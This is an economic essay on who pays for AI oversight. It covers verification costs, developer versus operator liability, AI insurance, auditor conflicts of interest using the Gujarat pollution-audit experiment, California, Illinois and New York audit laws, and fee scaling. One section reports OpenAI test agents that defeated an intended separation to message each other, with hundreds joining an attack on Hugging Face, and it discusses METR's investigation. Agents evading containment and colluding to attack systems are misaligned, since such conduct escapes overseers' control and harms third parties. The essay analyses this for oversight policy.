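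A company uses an agent when the agent costs less than a worker, and checks the agent's work when checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. Suppose a report costs $60 to write by hand and $2 with an agent, and checking the agent's version costs $40. A company that would bear little of the harm from a mistake might be willing to pay only $15 for checking, so it uses the agent unchecked and saves $58. If the law made it bear enough of the harm that it was willing to pay $50, it would check the report and still save $18.

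Unchecked use of AI grows as computing gets cheaper, even if no company becomes more careless. Suppose people can affordably check 40% of all tasks, spread evenly between easy and hard ones. When agents do 30% of tasks, 18% of all tasks are automated and unchecked. That share rises to 36% when agents do 60% of tasks, and to 60% when they do all of them.

The supply of good checkers may also shrink, because people learn to spot errors by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, halving the time people spend on this work eventually halves their stock of experience, unless they practise another way.

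Catalini and colleagues also argue that companies check too little because much of the benefit goes to others. One company's checks produce tools and lessons that its rivals can use, and a company that bears only part of the harm its agents cause gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. If each extra hour of checking prevents the same harm but costs steadily more than the last, a company that bears 20% of the harm will do a fifth of the checking that would be best for everyone.

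The logic is sound, but the paper mostly assumes the gap between the two costs. It takes wages, safety budgets and the growth of computing as given, and leaves the full mathematics of the verification market to a later version. The assumption fits human review well, since a person still needs several minutes to review an alert, but it fits automated screening badly because the cost of screening has fallen sharply.

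Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, leaving companies less safe than they think. They represent this with a penalty for shared errors, which they assume is large but do not measure. The danger is real, but people can be worse at checking. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check stopped most of the commands, while few of the human testers stopped them.

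### Making developers or operators liable

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, is the usual way to make a company account for losses to strangers. Calabresi's test would place it on whichever party can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, but with AI both the developer and the user can often help prevent it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) worked out how making either party liable affects the other's effort.

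In their model, a professional called the operator chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as a doctor might choose between an established medicine and surgery. An AI system advises on whether the risky option will go well, but it sometimes hallucinates, giving a plausible answer with no sound basis. The operator can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer, but customers can't see how much it has spent on this.

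If the operator is liable, she checks the system's advice whenever doing so benefits society on balance, because she would pay for the harm. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it won't have to pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it improves the system, but the operator may follow bad advice too readily because the developer will pay for any harm.

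The paper's own example shows how the better choice changes as the technology improves. The risky option is worth 4 to the operator. It has a 30% chance of harming someone, which costs the victim 20 and the operator's reputation 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Working through the model's formulas gives the combined gain of operator and developer after they have paid for any harm:

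| Share of advice with a sound basis at the start | Operator liable | Developer liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| 90% | 2.36 | 2.60 |

Operator liability is better up to about 65%, because it leads the operator to check. At 80% she still checks, but the developer's improvements are worth more than her checks. At 90% she stops checking even when she is liable, so operator liability achieves nothing that developer liability doesn't. The paper's main result is that operator liability can be the better rule only if it gets operators to monitor the AI. In the model, developer liability is always better for options that are worth taking even without advice.

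A third rule would make the operator liable unless she had checked, and the developer liable if she had. This weakens the case for plain operator liability further, but it can lead to wasteful checks made only to shift the blame. Courts would also need proof that she had checked, and sometimes of what she had found. Approval records may be weak proof, since a deployer whose staff approve each of an agent's actions in two seconds would have plenty of them.

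Better checking by operators can also lead developers to put too little effort into accuracy, because a liable developer expects to pay for fewer hallucinations when operators catch more of them.

The case for developer liability depends heavily on the assumption that customers can't see how much a developer has improved its system. De Chiara and colleagues show that if they could, making operators liable for harm would lead both developers and operators to put in the right amount of effort, because developers could charge more for a better product. An independent body that published trustworthy accuracy figures would therefore strengthen the case for operator liability.

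The model has one developer and one user, and it hasn't been tested against real cases. It also assumes that whoever is liable can pay.

### Companies too poor to pay

A company can't lose more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The law may demand the full amount, but this person will treat the accident as a loss of $30,000 and will take too little care. Lawyers call such a party "judgment proof".

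Suppose a small firm's agents have a 10% chance of causing that $100,000 of harm, and checks costing $2,700 would cut the chance to 2%. The checks would prevent $8,000 of expected harm, so the firm should buy them. But if the firm has only $30,000, it can't pay more than that in damages. The checks then reduce its expected payment by $2,400, which is less than they cost, so the firm is better off without them.

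That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm then expects to pay $3,000 if it skips the checks and nothing if it buys them, so it buys them. Amodei's proposal to hold AI companies to reasonable care would work better than strict liability for companies with few assets, if courts could tell who had been careful. With still fewer assets, the firm would skip the checks under either rule.

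*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that, under certain conditions, parties that can't pay for all the harm they cause can instead take too much care. It argues that this can't happen when care reduces only the size of the harm. A spending limit on an AI agent is an example of such care.

Some companies also arrange to have few assets that could be used to pay damages. When it became clear that a 1990 US law would in effect remove the limits on liability for oil spills, shipping companies and oil owners began trying to reduce their exposure. An AI company could similarly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

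In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, while some start-ups plausibly could not. The study used start-up finances from mid-2025, which are now out of date, so its conclusions about particular companies may be too.

### What insurers cover

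Insurance could fill part of this gap by providing money for victims, and an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But companies with too little money to pay for the harm they might cause have the least reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, if an owner with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium pays for harm the owner would never have had to cover.

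Insurers have started to sell policies for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several launches:

| Insurer | Start | Cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armilla | April 2025 | AI liability, raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | AI agents, $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability for mid-sized companies |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses |

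AIUC links its insurance policy to an audit, so customers pay for oversight as part of getting cover. Insurers that cover employment claims, such as discrimination in hiring, have begun to ask for documented controls on bias. Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion, and exclusions are also appearing in policies that protect company directors.

These policies suit ordinary mistakes much better than disasters. New York's RAISE Act counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, a threshold 20 times AIUC's $50 million. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. But those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. The economy is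 therefore largely uninsured against the worst harm AI might cause.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because AI failures may not be independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and one fault hits them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more in reserve in the second case. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that cyber insurers already face linked losses and sparse records of past incidents. It proposes pricing cover for AI agents from records of what they do, which might help with the sparse records but would do little about the linked losses.

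Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance settles who pays but doesn't remove this problem unless liability depends on whether the company verified its agents' limits and behaviour. Shavell had made the general point forty years earlier that insurers can give discounts for precautions they can see, but companies have less reason to take those their insurers can't see. If an insurer can't tell how well a power company trains its nuclear plant operators, for example, the company has less reason to train them. Similarly, a company deploying AI can show its insurer that it has bought screening software much more easily than it can show that its staff read the alerts.

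Trout thinks insurers could still make the leading developers safer, mainly by reducing the risk of catastrophes. Insurance has less to add for ordinary product failures, because customers already punish developers for those, much as advertisers have sometimes punished Facebook. Market pressure works less well against catastrophes, because they may hurt people who aren't customers, the damage to the industry's reputation also falls on careful rivals, and founders racing for market share tend to underestimate their own risks.

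Developers are unlikely to buy that cover by choice, so Trout proposes a law that makes the major ones insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. These developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from such a law, though the company didn't fund the research. Trout concedes that insurers have often failed to make their customers safer. Some set premiums too low because they wanted to win business, and others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

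A mutual insurer would make AI developers pay for part of the risk they share. If five developers split a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion for a disaster that one of them had caused, so each would want the mutual to inspect the other four. The mutual would have hardly any past disasters to go by, so it would have to base its premiums largely on those inspections. The developers would pay for the inspectors through those premiums.

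## Whether the payer influences the result

METR took no fee for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the credits and describes the terms of the work. Those terms gave OpenAI several ways to influence the result, and the credits were probably the weakest of them.

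OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a test of their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Three people couldn't read all that, so AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR warns that these agents were often unreliable. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers. That model may have shared some of the attackers' blind spots.

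OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation covered. OpenAI's own handling of the incident was out of scope, as were earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR kept the right to outline these terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

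METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator that turns down a fee can therefore still feel pressure to please the company, because the company decides whether to invite it back.

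Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained to StateScoop that the investigators had limited access and only a few days. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI originally planned for two days. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

### Why an auditor might shade a report

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If an honest, critical report has a 50% chance of driving the client away, it costs the firm $500,000 on average. A false report has a 2% chance of coming to light and costing the firm its licence, worth $10 million, so it costs $200,000 on average, and the firm does better by lying.

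A regulator could fix this by choosing the auditor itself. The auditor would not risk losing the client by writing a critical report, so even a 2% chance of exposure would keep it honest. The regulator could instead let the client choose, but recheck enough reports to raise the chance of exposure to 10%, so that lying costs the auditor $1 million on average. The client pays for the audit in both cases.

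### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on such reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted there with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the regulator a report.

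Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

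The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

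Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all the pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, while the colleges found about 56%, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

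The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

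This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it, so the worst polluters risked the most from an honest report. It is clearer that pollution fell than by how much, because capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine. They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but describe these numbers as far from definitive.

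### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment assigned plants to the new system at random, so it is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more truthful. It can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants got all the parts together. In particular, it can't show whether paying auditors from a pool would have helped if plants had still chosen their own auditors.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that this part alone would have helped much, because plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. They expect the other parts to be weak alone too. An auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a bribe, or keep a higher fee without doing more work. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone rechecks a few readings.

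The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. When it started, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The bonus probably caused this, but its timing wasn't randomized, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

The money in the pool also came from funds the researchers had raised, so the experiment didn't test a pool that the plants had to fund themselves. That probably matters little if contributions are compulsory and don't depend on what the auditors find.

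The reform's results are harder to predict for AI. A college can check an auditor's reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney two weeks later, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, and competent evaluators may honestly disagree about it. If a regulator paid for agreement, evaluators might therefore give safe, conventional answers. The regulator could instead recheck questions that have a right answer, such as whether a developer's logs were complete or whether staff opened the alerts they said they did.

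### Pools, assigned auditors and fees set by formula

Developers could pay evaluators through a pooled fund, an idea that Anthropic supports. If five developers each contributed $20 million a year, an evaluator who criticised one of them would still get paid. But if contributions were voluntary, that developer could withdraw its fifth of the money. A compulsory charge, like the levies that fund regulators, would remove that threat. The fund would also need managers, and if the developers appointed them, the managers might prefer evaluators who are lenient with all five.

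If a regulator assigned the evaluators, the cost would depend on how often the assignments changed. Suppose an evaluator spends $1 million learning how a developer works and $2 million on each yearly review. With a new evaluator every year, the cost is $3 million a year. If each evaluator stays for four years, the average falls to $2.25 million a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors have a lot to learn about each client. A long assignment gives the two sides time to become friendly, but the developer can't end it early in response to a bad report.

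Assigning evaluators also requires having enough of them to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model, and some already work for the developers they would have to assess.

The United States uses a formula to fund the body that checks its financial auditors. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. The board gets most of its money from a fee on companies with publicly traded shares, in proportion to their stock market value. If the board needed to raise $300 million from the fee and the companies were worth $60 trillion in total, a company worth $600 billion would pay $3 million, whatever the inspectors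 found.

This fee doesn't pay for the audits. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the board does roughly the job that the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of also making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A similar fee for AI would need a different formula, since some large developers have no publicly traded shares, and much of the value of a company like Google is unrelated to AI.

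### What California, Illinois and New York have decided

California has chosen to approve evaluators without paying them or assigning them to companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The company being assessed may pay the organization reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

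The company also chooses the verifier, and it doesn't have to hire one. It may still want to, because if it is sued over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards. That gives the company a reason to look for a verifier who is likely to approve of its work.

The ban on paying for results is useful, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping a verifier over a bad report, even if the fee was the same either way. The agency must plan for this when it writes its criteria, which have to address conflicts of interest and the verifier's independence from the company. It must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers. Gujarat also had certificates and penalties for auditors, but they achieved little until someone repeated the measurements.

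Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets standards for auditors' independence and creates a state registry of auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). From January 2029, unregistered auditors may not audit the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them, fearing that California's rules would conflict with national and international standards (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

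Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor each year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators, the auditor must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs and describe how it manages conflicts of interest. The developer still picks and pays the auditor. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would also make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year.

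New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, dropping a similar requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A second RAISE bill, which two legislators introduced in late October 2026, would bring back outside checks by having state-licensed "frontier examiners" evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. The bill would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including those that haven't released a product.

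The second bill isn't law. In early November it was in a state Senate committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. That summary mentions the licences and risk assessments every 90 days, but not who would hire or pay the examiners. Even with licensing, if developers could pick any licensed examiner, the system would look much like the one for auditing company accounts, and New York would need something like the accounting board's inspections to keep the examiners honest.

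### The case for letting companies hire their own evaluators

Direct hiring is quick, and a company may be more willing to show sensitive material to investigators it chose. The METR team reached OpenAI's offices 16 days after the period it studied ended, and published its report four weeks later. OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work. California, by contrast, doesn't have to publish its criteria for verifiers until 2028. If an agent is still doing damage, a slightly compromised investigation now could be more useful than a fully independent one next year.

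Companies may also be better than a regulator at judging who has the skills. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 argued that professional standards may matter even more than whether an auditor is a third party. They wanted certified auditors who would face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct. They also said that AI auditing barely exists as a profession yet, which is a reason to be patient about quality but also a reason not to rely on auditors' reputations.

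Reputation does have some effect. An evaluator caught hiding a problem would become much less useful to honest developers, because nobody would believe its reports. Even in Gujarat's corrupt market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with a few large firms, though recent US history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

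An evaluator of frontier models has few possible clients, which weakens the argument that concern for its reputation will keep it honest. A firm with a hundred clients can afford to lose one over an honest report, but a firm with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit rating agencies' ratings of the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

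### Separating the bill from the choice

The rating agencies and the old system in Gujarat don't show whether payment alone corrupts an auditor, because the party that paid was also the party that chose. Most of the current arrangements for AI combine the two roles in the same way:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new system | A pool of research money | Researchers, at random |
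| METR's investigation | METR, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI invited METR |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it hires a verifier | The company |
| Illinois's audits | The developer | The developer |

A government can limit a developer's influence over an evaluation even when the developer pays for it. The government could bill each developer for the actual cost of the evaluation, choose the evaluator and forbid the developer to replace the evaluator. The developer would then have little power over the evaluator's income. If the government instead paid for evaluations from taxes but let developers choose the evaluators, developers would still have influence, because lenient evaluators would get more work.

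Stan reports that a public body, the European Union, chose the 60 independent experts appointed in June 2026 to a scientific panel that supports the enforcement of the AI Act.

The evaluator also needs a legal right to see the evidence. METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to share, and it would have had the same problem if a charity or a government had bought the $400,000 of credits. Auditors in Illinois will have a right to the materials they reasonably need, but they will have to request them from a company that can hire someone else next year. Letting the state choose the auditors would remove that pressure, though the state would need staff who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

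## Whether obligations should rise in proportion to scale

Even a state with its own good evaluators has to decide how much oversight each company must provide and how to divide the cost of the rest. Duties could rise with the volume of AI use, start only above a threshold, depend on the risk of each use, or be the same for everyone. Fees are easier to scale than duties, because a regulator can charge a small developer a small fee but can't have it write only a small fraction of a safety plan.

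### One budget and three firms

Suppose a public body spends $100 million a year on overseeing three firms. Firm A handles 1,000 trillion tokens a year and earns $10 billion in revenue. Firm B handles only 100 trillion, through agents with access to customers' bank accounts, and also earns $10 billion. Firm C runs cheap models, handles 500 trillion tokens and earns $0.1 billion. In millions of dollars, they would pay:

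| Way of dividing the bill | A | B | C | C's payment as a share of its revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| By revenue | 49.8 | 49.8 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| By tokens | 62.5 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 31% |
| By tokens, with B's counted twentyfold for risk | 28.6 | 57.1 | 14.3 | 14% |

The charge by revenue is the only one C could easily afford. But under it, C would pay 0.5% of the bill while handling 31% of the tokens, so A and B would cover most of the oversight that C's traffic needs. A charge by tokens would correct that, but B would pay almost nothing, even though its agents could empty people's bank accounts.

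Counting each of B's tokens twenty times assigns most of the bill to B, where the danger is, but the result depends heavily on the weight the regulator picks. B would pay $25 million with a weight of five and $76.9 million with a weight of fifty.

Companies could also lower their joint bill by merging if each company paid an equal share, but not if shares were proportional to tokens or revenue. With equal shares, A and B could merge and cut their joint bill from $66.7 million to $50 million. If C instead split into five equal companies, there would be seven companies, and C's five would together pay $71.4 million. With proportional shares, the five would pay the same total as C alone, which is $31.3 million by tokens or $0.5 million by revenue.

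### Equal duties and fixed costs

Someone whose medical records leak suffers the same harm whether the AI agent came from a large company or a start-up, which is a good reason to give every company the same duties. Equal duties are also simple, and they stop customers from moving to a small supplier just because nobody checks it.

Their weakness is fixed costs. Suppose a law makes every developer write a safety plan, employ a compliance officer and buy a yearly audit, costing a total of $2 million. That is 0.02% of A's revenue and 2% of C's, but 40% for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. The start-up may close or sell itself to a larger rival, which is roughly what David Sacks fears.

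Audits also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies worth $75 million or less paid their auditors a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from having an auditor check their internal controls.

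Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax is easier on small firms than most AI rules are, because every firm already files taxes and few have a compliance team. This is probably right if the tax is based on a figure firms already report, such as revenue, but the argument is less convincing if they would first have to learn to measure what is taxed.

Some duties hardly burden small firms even when they apply equally to all firms. A rule that a person must approve every payment above $10,000 costs very little for a firm whose AI agents make three such payments a year. The cost rises with the number of payments, so the regulator doesn't have to adjust the rule for firm size. Rules of conduct like this can reasonably apply to everyone. Small firms mainly need relief from requirements to write plans, appoint officers and undergo audits.

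### Duties above a threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for the largest services. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them, pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data and pay a supervision fee. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, and those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt from many of these too. The European Commission can therefore concentrate on a few dozen very large services instead of thousands of platforms, and the fixed costs fall on companies that can afford them.

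*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for a US federal law from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would similarly limit its duties to a handful of well-funded frontier developers. ARI argues that the most serious risks are concentrated there. That is plausible for help with biological weapons, where the risk depends on how capable the model is, but much less plausible for fraud or leaks of records, which a less capable model can cause if a deployer gives it the wrong permissions.

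Which of the three firms pay, and how much, depends on what the threshold measures. If duties began at 200 trillion tokens, B would be exempt, and A would pay $66.7 million and C $33.3 million, in proportion to their tokens. If duties began at $500 million of revenue, as New York's levy does, C would be exempt, and A and B would pay $50 million each.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a platform earns €1 of profit per user and the extra duties cost €5 million a year once it reaches 45 million users. With 44.9 million users it makes €44.9 million, and with 45 million it makes only €40 million. It would need 49.9 million users to make €44.9 million again. A platform that expects to keep growing will accept this, but one that expects to stall at 46 million might prefer to stop advertising and stay under the threshold. In France, where many employment duties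 start at 50 employees, economists have long noticed an unusually large number of firms with 49 or slightly fewer.

A company can also stay under a threshold by splitting its business. The Digital Services Act counts each service's users separately, so a company with two services of 40 million users each stays under the threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition, forbids companies from dividing their services to avoid its user thresholds. New York's law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. Neither rule stops a company from selling part of its business to an unrelated owner. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on "AI firms" could lead companies to break up into specialised ones, though they don't think this would always be harmful.

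Companies will also dispute how their users are counted. Zalando, an online fashion shop, reported about 83 million monthly users in the EU but argued that only about 31 million counted, because the rules for platforms covered only the part of its business in which outside sellers offer goods. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected that argument because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen the outside sellers' listings. A search company could similarly dispute whether everyone who sees an AI summary above their results is a user of AI.

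Regulators can soften the jump by charging only for the tokens or revenue above the threshold, much as a higher rate of income tax applies only to the income above a certain level. An audit is harder to divide, but a mid-sized company could have one every third year. For services that hover around the threshold, the Digital Services Act keeps the extra duties in place until a service has stayed below it for a full year.

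### Duties that rise with volume

A duty proportional to volume has no sudden jumps, and it suits the parts of oversight whose cost rises with traffic, such as automated screening and alert review. If a developer's traffic grows fivefold, its duty to screen grows with it, without any change to the law.

Proportional increases suit some oversight obligations badly. Measuring a failure rate takes about as many checks at a high volume as at a low one, so requiring ten times as many samples when the volume is ten times higher would add little useful information. Most of the cost of a safety plan or an incident hotline is also fixed.

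Scaling obligations with volume also requires a unit of measurement, and tokens are a poor guide to how much oversight an agent needs. The choice of unit has caused problems even in a market where transactions have been counted for more than a century.

### A charge on every share traded

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options that lets regulators reconstruct who did what. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit considered who should pay for it in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025). The court's opinion traces the database to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell by nearly $1 trillion within minutes.

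The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, issued a rule in 2012 that required the stock exchanges and FINRA to create it. FINRA is a nonprofit organisation that supervises brokers. The exchanges and FINRA own the database and vote on its budget, while brokers can only advise. The costs turned out far higher than the SEC expected:

| | SEC's estimate in 2016 | Actual cost |
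| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the database | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, with work still to do |
| Running it for a year | $36.5–55 million | nearly $200 million in 2023 |

By August 2025 the yearly bill had reached $250 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025).

In 2023 the SEC approved a charge based on the number of shares traded. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA would each pay a third. Each one's rate is its third of the budget divided by the total number of shares traded. Brokers that trade more therefore pay more of the bill, but an increase in total trading doesn't make the bill larger. For example, if the brokers on the buying side have to cover $70 million and people trade 2 trillion shares, their rate is $0.000035 per share. If trading doubles and the budget stays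 the same, the rate halves.

The first regular fee under the order was $0.000035 per share for each of the two brokers, according to FINRA CAT's *CAT Fee Alert 2024-1* (2024). On a trade of 1,000 shares, each paid 3.5 cents. An options contract normally counts as the 100 shares it covers. A separate fee of $0.000013 per share was to run until brokers had paid $212 million towards past costs, according to FINRA CAT's *CAT Fee Alert 2024-2* (2024).

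This unit is easy to count but reflects the cost poorly. The database also records orders that never lead to a trade, so a firm that places and cancels thousands of orders adds to the cost without adding to its own bill. The plan that the 2023 order replaced would have charged some firms by the number of messages they sent. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that exchanges have since suggested saving money by leaving out the quotes of options market makers, firms that constantly post prices at which they will buy and sell.

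### Why the court struck the charge down

The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the order, and on 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck it down. The court objected that the order let exchanges pass their third on to brokers, who could then end up paying everything. It did not object to counting shares. The SEC's earlier decisions had required both sides to contribute, and the SEC hadn't explained the change.

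The court also worried about incentives. The SEC had argued that exchanges would keep costs down because they would pay a third of them, but the order let them avoid paying that third. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the order, complained that "nobody with financial skin in the game" would set or review the budget. Finally, the court objected that the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis even though the costs had since multiplied.

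The exchanges' position has some merit, since they had paid the whole cost until then and only FINRA had asked to pass on its full share. The court acknowledged this, but noted that the order put no limit on such requests and that brokers couldn't challenge the SEC's decisions on those requests in court.

The judges delayed the effect of their ruling so that the SEC could respond. The SEC then approved a two-year interim arrangement that, like the earlier one, charges by shares traded and splits the cost into thirds, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The two challengers went back to the same court. By May 2026 they had the support of the securities industry's main trade association (SIFMA, *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026) and of a senator and 11 other members of Congress (*Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of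 Congress*, 2026).

For May to December 2026, FINRA proposed a rate of $0.000001 per share, one thirty-fifth of the 2024 rate (Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026)). The rate depends on both trading and how much money the database still needs, so running costs didn't necessarily fall by the same proportion. Brokers also owed $0.000002 per share towards the last $39 million of past costs, according to the exchange operator MIAX (2026).

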